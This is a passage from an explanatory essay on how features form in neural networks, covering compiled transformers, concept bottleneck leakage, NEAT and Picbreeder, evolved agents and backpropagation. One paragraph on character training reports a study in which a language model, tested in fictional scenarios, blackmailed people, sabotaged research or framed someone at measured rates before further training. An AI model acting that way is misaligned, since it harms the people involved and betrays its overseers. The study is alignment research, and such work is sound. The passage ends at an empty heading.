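4. Because $e^{100}$ is so much larger than $e^0$, later positions get practically no weight and the others share it equally. At "c", the layer computes ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅓ and writes this into `frac_prevs`.
5. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the model outputs `frac_prevs`.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
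| Weight on each token averaged | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Researchers know which activation carries which variable in a compiled model, so they can use these models to check whether interpretability methods give the right answer. Lindner and colleagues regard passing this check as a minimum standard, because compiled models are simpler and tidier than trained ones.

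Models with different features can still produce the same outputs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two models compiled from programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One program applies a single joint rule, and the other combines separate variables for "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b". The two models agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

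Even a little training can undo a designer's choices. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream of compiled models into fewer dimensions, with a loss that penalised differences from each layer's original outputs. The model that counts x's needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed model seemed to store a number's place as a single quantity.

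Later compilers handle more kinds of program. *ALTA* (2024) added loops, although it has limited support for numerical calculation and can't express models that output probabilities, as language models do. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiled arithmetic into existing language models by adding dimensions to their residual streams and calculating the weights instead of training them. With the compiled weights, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B scored 99.17% on 1,200 six-digit problems and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B scored 100%. When fine-tuned on 12,800 examples instead, the same models scored 42.2% and 61.7%. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists other projects that have compiled a processor and a file system into Qwen models.

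Compiling a program into a network requires someone to know the program already. People can write a program for addition, but nobody can write one for recognising a wolf or continuing an arbitrary text.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to do a task while also making a linear projection of its activations match those of a compiled model. Adding noise to the matched directions hurt performance much more than adding noise to random ones, so the model was using the features they had put in. On a bracket-balancing task, it scored 98.5% on sequences three times as long as those in training, against 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But a model trained in the same way to count x's scored 2.8% on longer sequences, although the compiled program works at any length it was built for. The features matched the program's variables on inputs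 like those in training but apparently stopped matching them on less similar inputs.

### Architecture as design

A designer can also fix how a network will treat whatever features it learns. The best-known example is convolution, in which a unit applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every place in an image. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the filter has weights −1 and 1. It subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and ReLU turns this into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The filter has found where a bright patch begins. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, so does the response. In symbols, if $T$ shifts an image and $f$ applies the filter, then

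$$f(Tx) = T f(x)$$

Training still determines which pattern the filter detects, but the design makes the filter respond to that pattern in the same way wherever it appears. InceptionV1 therefore doesn't need to learn a separate curve detector for each part of the image. In most real networks the response is only approximately the same across positions, because they skip some positions to save computation and pad the edges of images with zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce found in 2020 that convolutional networks encode absolute position, and that the padding helps them do it, although designers had not meant it to carry any information.

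The choice of activation function can also build in regularities. The networks on Picbreeder are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. If $x$ is the horizontal distance from the centre, a unit that computes $e^{-x^2}$ gives 0.78 at both $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$. If later units receive $x$ only through this unit, the picture must be symmetrical, whatever their weights. The network then stores the symmetry once instead of separately for each half, which is part of what researchers mean by a unified factored representation. A sine function similarly makes a pattern repeat. However, the designer only makes these functions available, and the search or training that follows determines how the network uses them.

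### Naming the feature in the loss

Most concepts people care about, such as the colour of a bird's wing, are not regularities that an architecture can supply. The designer can instead collect labels for them and train particular units to match. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network in two parts. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a layer with one unit per concept, and a classifier $f$ predicts the target from those units alone. Training both parts together reduces

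$$L = \underbrace{L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big)}_{\text{is the final answer right?}} + \;\lambda \underbrace{\sum_{j} L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)}_{\text{does each unit match its label?}}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $c_j$ is the label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. One of the tests used 11,788 photographs of birds. The network had to describe each bird with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then name its species. Another used 36,369 knee X-rays, where the network graded arthritis by way of concepts that doctors use. The networks predicted both the concepts and the final answers well. If the classifier uses the concepts as people understand them, a doctor could look at the concept layer, notice that one value is wrong, and correct it.

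But a unit can match its label without responding to the thing the label names. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. One likely reason is that the dataset's users assigned the bird attributes by species, so every bird of a species had the same 112 labels, even if its wing was out of sight. A unit could therefore match the "red wing" label by recognising the species from the head, just as a classifier could use snow to identify the wolves in the 20 training photographs.

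*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that concept units respond to the right parts of an image if the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always appear together.

### Leakage

Even an accurate concept unit can pass on information beyond its concept, because most of these models output a probability for each concept instead of a plain yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates this with a network that has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using units for only two of the digits. With yes-or-no outputs, the classifier couldn't tell the other eight digits apart, because both units would give "no" for all of them. But suppose one unit detects fours, and gives 0.08 for a typical 9, which looks a bit like a 4, and 0.01 for a typical 0. Both values correctly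 indicate that the digit is not a 4, and the classifier can still use the difference between them to tell an odd digit from an even one.

Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task, which occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit's output $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the answer $Y$ than the concept's true value $C_i$ does. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the information about the answer that the probabilities add beyond their yes-or-no versions.

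That shows that extra information is present, but not that the classifier uses it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two experiments that test whether it does. In the first, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a truck might have a frog's labels, and retrained the models. The labels then carried no information about the images, so a model that relied only on what its concepts mean should have guessed the class no better than chance, which is 10% on one image collection and 1% on the other. In the second, they trained models on the correct labels and then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should help, or at least not harm, a classifier that uses the concepts' meaning. If accuracy falls, the classifier had been relying on something in the predicted values that the concepts themselves don't contain. The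 paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. An earlier kind, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its classifier read the class from the exact strength of each concept's activation.

Rounding every output to 0 or 1 would prevent this kind of leakage, but the classifier would lose information about how certain each concept was. It would also lose accuracy whenever the chosen concepts left out something the task required. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests adding another condition to training. The usual loss requires the concept to be predictable from the unit, which doesn't stop the unit from holding other information. The added condition requires the unit's value to be predictable from the concept. A unit that gives 0.08 for some digits and 0.01 for others would fail this condition, since knowing that a digit is "not a four" doesn't determine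 which value to expect.

### Asking for a form without naming the features

Labels are expensive, and a designer may not know which concepts a task needs. Another approach is to specify the properties that good features should have and use training to find features that have them. One such property is disentanglement, in which each unit tracks one factor that varies independently in the data, such as an object's size or brightness. For some years researchers hoped that networks could learn such units from unlabelled images.

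Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that images vary in size $s$ and brightness $b$, which are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that stores $u$ and $v$ can reproduce every image exactly as well as one that stores $s$ and $b$, but changing an object's size alone changes both of its units. Nothing in the images shows which pair is the right one. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors $z$ whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

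$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every new quantity depends on every original factor. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting weights and the tuning often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The theorem rules out getting disentanglement from the data alone, but it is still possible if the architecture happens to suit the data or the designer supplies some labels. Disentanglement therefore depends partly on the designer's assumptions, whether or not anyone has stated them.

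Gradient routing lets the designer choose where a feature forms. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The designer marks which examples should affect which parts of the network, and training blocks the other updates. In a simple version, the change to a weight $w$ after an example $x$ is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, m_w(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $m_w(x)$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, routing 0 to 4 through one half of its compressed code and 5 to 9 through the other. A separate network trained to reconstruct digits from the second half alone failed on 0 to 4. Routing determines where information about the low digits goes, but training still chooses the features that encode it. Anthropic, the company that makes the language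 model Claude, announced work in 2026 with a similar aim, isolating hazardous knowledge in modules that people can switch off.

A third constraint limits the connections between units. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers removed only a circuit's units from the model, performance on the task collapsed.

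One circuit in the model closes quoted text in computer code with the matching kind of quotation mark. It uses two units whose features nobody specified. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. An attention layer uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the quoted text.

Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits clearer but reduces its capability. The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones. Larger models ease the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the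 nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Training towards a character

Companies that build language models also try to design a model's whole character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well training in good behaviour generalizes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set to about 1%. A much smaller set, in which Claude advised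 users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well on this test and better on a separate, broader assessment, even though its examples were much less similar to the test.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training barely carried over to other tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same examples of good behaviour can teach a model different values, depending on which documents about its intended character it was trained on beforehand. All these experiments measured behaviour, so they don't establish which internal features the training produced.

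### Whose content is it?

Philosophers call content derived if it comes from people's interpretations or intentions, as with an English sentence or the label "wolf", and original if it doesn't. John Searle argued that whatever computers represent has derived content. Daniel Dennett replied that natural selection designed human brains, so if being designed makes content derived, the content of human thoughts is derived too. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions, but it suggests that a feature can have original content even if someone designed it.

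A designer's intention may affect only what a unit is called, or it may also shape the network's weights. Suppose someone swaps the names "red wing" and "hooked beak" on two units of a trained bird classifier. This would mislead people reading the concept layer, but every activation and answer would stay the same. Insofar as a unit is about red wings because of its name, it borrows that content from the people who named it. Swapping the training labels for the two concepts before training, however, would have produced a different network. The designer's intention therefore helped cause the weights, and on a theory that bases content on functions, this could give the unit the function of indicating red wings.

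Leakage is a good test because the network uses a unit in a way its designer didn't intend. Suppose the "red wing" unit gives 0.30 for one species and 0.35 for another, neither has any red on its wings, and the classifier uses the difference to tell them apart. The difference doesn't reflect any difference in redness, but it accurately indicates the species. If the unit has only the content its designer intended, that content can't explain why the classifier gets the species right. For Millikan, the classifier is the unit's consumer, and the difference helped it in training because it matched a difference in species. The unit then carries content about species that nobody intended, possibly alongside the content about wings.

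The order of training also matters. If both parts of the network train together, the task term changes the encoder too and can push information about species into the unit. Designers can instead train the encoder on the concept labels first, and then train the classifier on the encoder's outputs. The leaked information is then a by-product that the classifier has learned to use. On a theory like Neander's, where content depends on what the producing system was selected to respond to, there is less reason to count this by-product as content. On Millikan's theory, the order makes little difference. A third option is to train the classifier on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's outputs, so that it never learns to use small differences such as that between 0.30 and 0.35.

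The question hardly arises for a compiled program, because the same person designs both the variable and everything that reads it. In Tracr's example, `is_x` is 1 at every "x", which is why the attention layer uses it. The case that a feature's content is borrowed from its designer is weakest here, even though the whole network is designed.

The shuffled labels are the opposite case. The "red wing" unit in a bird classifier trained on shuffled labels would keep its name, and its designer could still want it to detect red wings, but its training would have had no connection with them. If the classifier still beat chance, it would be using information in the unit that is unrelated to its name. It would be strange to say that this unit represents red wings and is usually wrong. The designer's intention seems to give a feature content only if that intention affects how the network produces and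 uses the feature.

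## Features found by evolutionary search

The person running an evolutionary search supplies a way of changing networks at random and a way of choosing among the results, but doesn't have to specify any features. Features form in the chosen networks because they contribute to behaviour that gets a network selected, or because they happen to be in a network that behaves well for other reasons.

### Change, score and copy

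Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved networks that steer a simulated agent along the bottom row of a grid. Blocks fall one at a time, and the agent should catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. A genome, which is a list of several thousand whole numbers from 0 to 255, encodes each network.

1. Start with a population of 100 genomes.
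2. Build each network and test it on all 80 possible starting conditions. Call the fraction it handles correctly $w$.
3. Give the network a score of $S = 1.1^{80(2w-1)}$.
4. Fill the next generation with 100 copies, drawing each parent at random with a probability proportional to its score.
5. Mutate the copies. Each number has a 0.5% chance of changing to a random value. Occasionally, a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers doubles or disappears.
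6. Return to step 2, for 10,000 generations in all.

A network that gets 60 of the 80 cases right scores 45.3, and one that gets 61 right scores 54.8, so the extra correct decision raises a network's expected number of copies by 21%. The procedure never calculates which change would improve a network.

### NEAT

Many evolutionary methods change only a network's weights and keep its structure fixed. NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, also evolves the structure. A NEAT genome has one gene for each unit and one for each connection. A connection gene records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is on, and a number that marks when the connection first arose in the search.

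NEAT starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Some mutations change weights, and others add a connection between two existing units. A third kind inserts a new unit into an existing connection, disabling that connection and replacing it with two new ones. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the one out of it gets the old weight, so the network initially behaves much as before. Networks grow only when these additions survive selection.

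The history markers let NEAT cross two networks, which is otherwise difficult. Suppose two networks have hidden units that do jobs A, B and C, but the first has them in that order and the second in reverse. A child with the first two units of the first network and the last unit of the second gets A, B, A and can't do job C. NEAT avoids many such losses by matching genes with the same marker, whatever their position. In this example, parent A has inserted a unit $h$, parent B has inserted a unit $k$, and parent A has the higher score.

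| Marker | Connection | Weight in parent A | Weight in parent B | Child's gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ to output | 0.8 (off) | 0.6 | From A or B at random |
| 2 | $y$ to output | −0.5 | −0.4 (off) | From A or B at random |
| 3 | $x$ to $h$ | 1.0 | None | From A |
| 4 | $h$ to output | 0.8 | None | From A |
| 5 | $y$ to $k$ | None | 1.0 | None |
| 6 | $k$ to output | None | −0.4 | None |

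New structure often lowers a network's score until later mutations adjust its weights. To keep it from dying out at once, NEAT divides the population into species of similar networks. It measures the distance between two genomes as

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

where $E$ counts the unmatched genes that are newer than anything in the other genome, $D$ counts the other unmatched genes, $N$ is the number of genes in the larger genome, and $\overline{W}$ is the average difference in weight between matching genes. The constants set how much each term matters. For the two parents above, counting connection genes only, $E = 2$, $D = 2$, $N = 4$ and $\overline{W} = 0.15$. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_3 = 0.4$, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.06 = 1.06. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, the parents belong to different species.

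NEAT then divides each network's score by the size of its species. A score of 60 in a species of 30 becomes 2, while a score of 20 in a species of 5 becomes 4. A small species whose networks have a new unit can therefore have offspring even though its members score lower, which gives the unit time to become useful.

### CPPNs and Picbreeder

The best-known networks evolved with NEAT are Picbreeder's CPPNs. They take a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and output its hue, saturation and brightness. Each unit's activation function also evolves, and can be any of a set that includes sines and bell curves. This makes it easy for mutations to build on a regularity. For example, if a network has the symmetrical unit $g = e^{-x^2}$, a mutation might add a unit that computes $\sin(5g + 3y)$, whose pattern is more complicated but still symmetrical.

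Picbreeder used people's choices instead of a score. A user started with random networks or with an image that someone else had published. The site showed 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated and crossed their networks to make the next 15. Users could also set the mutation strength and publish images for others to continue from. The site ran from 2008 to about 2016. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a surviving dataset of 9,758 published images and their ancestry. Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but one lasted 765.

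Picbreeder users were given no target, and they often changed direction when something unexpected appeared. One line of published images went from a face to an eye, then to a frog, and then to a car. A search for cars would probably have discarded the frog. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley set Picbreeder images as targets for evolution, and the search failed to reproduce them. Scoring each generation by its resemblance to the target can eliminate the intermediate images that would have led to it.

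CPPNs are also unusually easy to inspect. A photograph classifier has too many possible inputs to test them all, but a CPPN drawing a 128 × 128 image has only 16,384, one for each pixel. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel therefore shows its output for every input in a single picture. The unit that computes $e^{-x^2}$ appears as a bright vertical band, and a sine unit might appear as stripes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses such pictures to compare evolved networks with gradient-trained ones that draw the same images.

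A CPPN has no sensors, so its units vary only with position on the canvas. If a unit produces the dark patch that people see as a skull's mouth, it is connected to mouths through the people who chose the picture. Networks that control simulated agents are better cases for asking whether evolved features represent anything, because the agents respond to objects and can respond incorrectly.

### Beer's circles and diamonds

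Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves left and right and senses an object's distance along seven rays. Seven sensory neurons feed five interconnected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. The search evolved the connection weights and other neuron settings, such as response speed. After 80 generations, the best agent averaged 99.83% on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

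The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get narrower until the agent is underneath it. If the object is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The agent doesn't classify the object first and then act on the result.

Beer explained this behaviour with dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time. He treated the neurons, the body and the falling object as a single system. In one graph, he plotted the output of one interneuron together with the object's height and its horizontal distance from the agent, without assigning content to any of them. He concluded that in a real sense the network does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, because the distinction arises only as the network, body and surroundings interact.

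In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark replies that this approach may leave out something that matters in more complex agents. He imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. The child might move the wrong way and immediately know it was a mistake. Describing this requires distinguishing the child's judgment about the world from the child's movement. That distinction doesn't apply to Beer's agent, because its movements are the only evidence of any judgment.

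Clark's example doesn't show that Beer's agent contains representations, but Beer's analysis doesn't rule them out on every theory. On Shea's theory, the answer depends on whether some internal state comes to correlate with the object's shape during the scan, and whether that correlation explains why the agent goes the right way. It would not matter that the agent had to move to produce the correlation. Beer's analysis counts more strongly against the idea that the network stores a category of "circle" that would work in any body.

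### Measuring what the sensors leave out

Marstaller and colleagues made a version of this task that an agent can't solve by reacting to its current sensor readings. Their agent has four sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight possible readings reveal the block's size. The blocks also fall diagonally, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments to predict where a block will land.

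They then measured how much the network's internal state reveals about the world beyond what the sensors reveal at that moment. If $E$ is the state of the environment, $M$ the network's internal state and $S$ the sensor readings, the measure is

$$R = I(E : M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the world that remains once the sensor readings are known, and the second is what remains once the internal state is also known. Suppose a reading fits a large block and a small one equally well, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An internal unit that is always on for large blocks and off for small ones removes that bit, so $R$ is 1. If the unit matches the block's size 90% of the time, $R$ is about 0.53. A camera's internal state has an $R$ of 0 because it only copies what the sensor receives.

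Marstaller and colleagues used four yes-or-no facts for $E$: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the right, whether it is large, and whether it is moving right. They ran the search 200 times with artificial neural networks and 200 times with "Markov brains", whose units are either on or off and combine through logic gates. Average $R$ rose along with performance over the 10,000 generations in both kinds of network, but $R$ rose further in the Markov brains. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains reached a perfect score, whereas the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80.

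Both kinds of network also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present, which suggests that they had evolved a form of memory. One perfect Markov brain contains a simple example. Its unit 6 follows the rule

$$6_{\text{next}} = \text{not } 4 \;\text{ and }\; (0 \text{ or } 6)$$

When unit 0, a sensor, detects a block, unit 6 turns on and stays on after the block has left that sensor, until unit 4 resets it. Most of the network is harder to interpret. Information about a fact such as the block's size is often spread over several units. Marstaller and colleagues could write out the rule for every unit but could not explain in simple terms how the whole network works.

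The rise in $R$ is good evidence that evolution can produce internal states that carry information about absent or ambiguous things, but weaker evidence that the agents succeed because of those states. At the end of the runs, $R$ correlated with performance in the Markov brains (0.55) but not significantly in the neural networks (−0.10). In the terms of the philosophical debate, $R$ measures a loose kind of indication, with the sensors' share removed. It doesn't test for a consumer, so it also counts information that nothing else in the network uses.

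### What selection acts on

Selection in these experiments acts on the behaviour of whole networks. If a mutation creates a unit that tracks the block's direction but doesn't affect the motors, the agent's score stays the same. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, point out that such a mutation is neutral, so the population can lose it by chance before a later mutation connects the unit to anything. They also note that an agent could carry information about an approaching threat without responding to it, or perform well by reacting only to its sensors.

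Unused parts can also survive by chance. The perfect Markov brain has twelve units that are not sensors, but the published rules cover only eight of them because the other four do nothing. These four did no harm, so selection did not remove them. A unit that tracked something in the world, such as the block, without affecting the agent's behaviour could persist in the same way, copied along with the parts that worked. On a teleosemantic theory, it would have no selected function, however closely it tracked the block, because its tracking does not explain why the search kept it.

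Schossau and colleagues tested what happens when selection rewards internal information directly. In the block-catching task, they set an agent's fitness to

$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{R}{R_{\max}} + 1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of correct decisions out of 80. An agent with half the maximum possible $R$ gets a bonus of 50%, worth slightly more than four correct decisions. Populations selected in this way improved faster and ended with better average performance than those selected on performance alone. This fits the idea that ordinary selection loses internal changes that would have become useful later. But four other measures of a network's structure or activity also helped, including the length of the genome, so the benefit was not specific to information about the world.

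The result of the search also depends on the situations in which it tests networks. Beer's best agent is bad at catching circles from two ranges of starting positions. Both ranges lie between the 24 positions used in selection, so performance there could not affect which networks survived. The wolf classifier's 20 training photographs left a similar gap.

Internal organisation can still affect selection indirectly, through a network's offspring. Picbreeder users never saw the weights, but they saw how the images changed when the weights mutated. If nearly every mutation ruins an image, its network will rarely have offspring that anyone wants to continue from. Kumar and colleagues describe research by Joost Huizinga and others, who found that Picbreeder networks often let one vary an apple's size separately from the angle of its stem. Selection over many generations could favour this kind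 of organisation, even if no user was looking for it.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

If networks learn before the search scores them, selection can favour features that are useless in the untrained network. Biologists call the influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) briefly trained every network in each generation by gradient descent, then chose parents by their performance after training. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with some random noise, so nothing a parent learned passed directly to its offspring.

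In one task, networks had to connect items with their attributes, for example, a canary with flying and singing. Before training, networks evolved for 4,000 generations were no better at this than the initial networks. But they learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned to separate items at every level at about the same time.

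The journal *eLife* published the paper, calling the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison that would show how much selection contributed. Another noted that similar methods already existed and suggested that evolution may simply have pushed all the items apart inside the network, making the problem easier for gradient descent. A control with randomly chosen parents would be especially informative. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so over 4,000 generations noise alone would spread them to a standard deviation of about 0.6. Larger starting weights can speed up learning by themselves, so the result doesn't yet establish that selection found useful features.

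### Searching for activations

Evolutionary search can also look for activations instead of networks. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) began with an untrained image classifier and a training photograph. They made 240 noisy versions of the activations in an early layer, passed each through the rest of the network, and kept the 20 that gave the correct label the highest probability. They averaged pairs of these, added more noise and repeated the process, then moved on to the next layer. Once they had good activations for every photograph, they used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce them.

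On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the resulting network classified 61.6% of test images correctly, compared with 62.3% for a network trained by ordinary gradient training. The gap was wider, 69.2% against 71.8%, when training also used shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. The activations found by the search pointed in very different directions from those in gradient-trained networks, but this is hard to interpret because two networks with the same features in a different order would also look different. A second measure, based on how similar the activations for different photographs are, doesn't depend on the order of the units. It also changed differently during training than it did in gradient-trained networks.

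This search selects internal states directly, so it can find a useful pattern without needing a mutation that produces it. However, it selects a pattern separately for each photograph, using that photograph's label, so two pictures of wolves don't have to share a feature. Vegesna and Dahal found that they had to smooth the patterns before a network could learn them well. Any feature that applies to new photographs has to come from the gradient training that follows.

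### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text. In the main experiments, ten agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared an archive of published images. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. Some runs gave the agents different personalities, such as a fondness for images that recall campfire smoke. The instructions told the models to evolve images resembling familiar objects, a loose goal that Picbreeder's human users did not have. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, however, describes a search with no target image and no definition of progress.

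The table shows how well each archive's images matched the names of 1,824 common objects, and how varied the images and their captions were. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Who chose | Match to objects | Variety of images | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini, no personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
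| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With 1,000 personalities, the models came close to people on all three scores. But 10–20% of the images in these archives were noisy patterns that depict nothing recognisable, which may have inflated the variety of the captions. The models also tended to return to the same few images and make smaller jumps between ideas. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 and often got stuck on mushroom shapes.

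Earle and colleagues also examined a skull-drawing network that the models had evolved. When they changed its weights one at a time, the image usually changed smoothly and still resembled a skull. No single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, whereas some weights do in the skull network that people evolved on Picbreeder. The smooth changes suggest that a search can produce fairly orderly features without human choosers, but the evidence comes from one rather crude skull. It also can't separate the effect of having no fixed target from the effect of NEAT, which builds each network up from a smaller one.

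## Features learned by gradient descent

Unlike evolutionary search, gradient descent calculates which weight changes would lower the loss before making them. How this calculation treats hidden units largely determines which features form.

### Backpropagation on two weights

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input $x$, one hidden activation $h$ and one output $y$. With a target $t$ and a squared-error loss, it is

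$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = y - t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y - t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (y - t)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y - t)\,w_2\,x$$

Suppose $x = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 2$ and $t = 2$. The hidden activation is 0.5 and the output is 1, so $y - t = -1$. The gradient is −2 for $w_1$ and −0.5 for $w_2$. Both are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and $w_2$ rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The output rises from 1 to 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

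In a larger network, a hidden unit $i$ can feed many units in the next layer. If $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, the effects add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}$$

The outgoing weights appear in this sum, so the loss affects a hidden unit's incoming weights only through the unit's effect on the output. If $w_2$ were 0 in the small network, the output would be 0 and the error −2, but the gradient for $w_1$ would be −2 × 0 × 1 = 0, so $w_1$ would not change, whatever the unit responded to. The gradient for the outgoing weight $w_2$ would still be −2 × 0.5 = −1, so $w_2$ would rise to 0.1, and $w_1$ would begin to change at the next step.

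With many examples, the gradient for $w_2$ is the average of $(y - t)h$. An unused unit therefore gains influence if its activation tends to be high when the output is too low. In an evolutionary search, the same connection forms only when a mutation happens to make it. Gradient descent is closer to Dretske's account of the rat, where an internal state comes to control lever pressing because of what it already indicates.

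Some weight changes do not depend on a unit's effects. Designers can add a loss term for the unit itself, as in concept bottleneck models. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the weights of a unit that never becomes useful shrink toward zero. Without weight decay, such a unit can keep its random starting weights indefinitely.

### Features nobody specified

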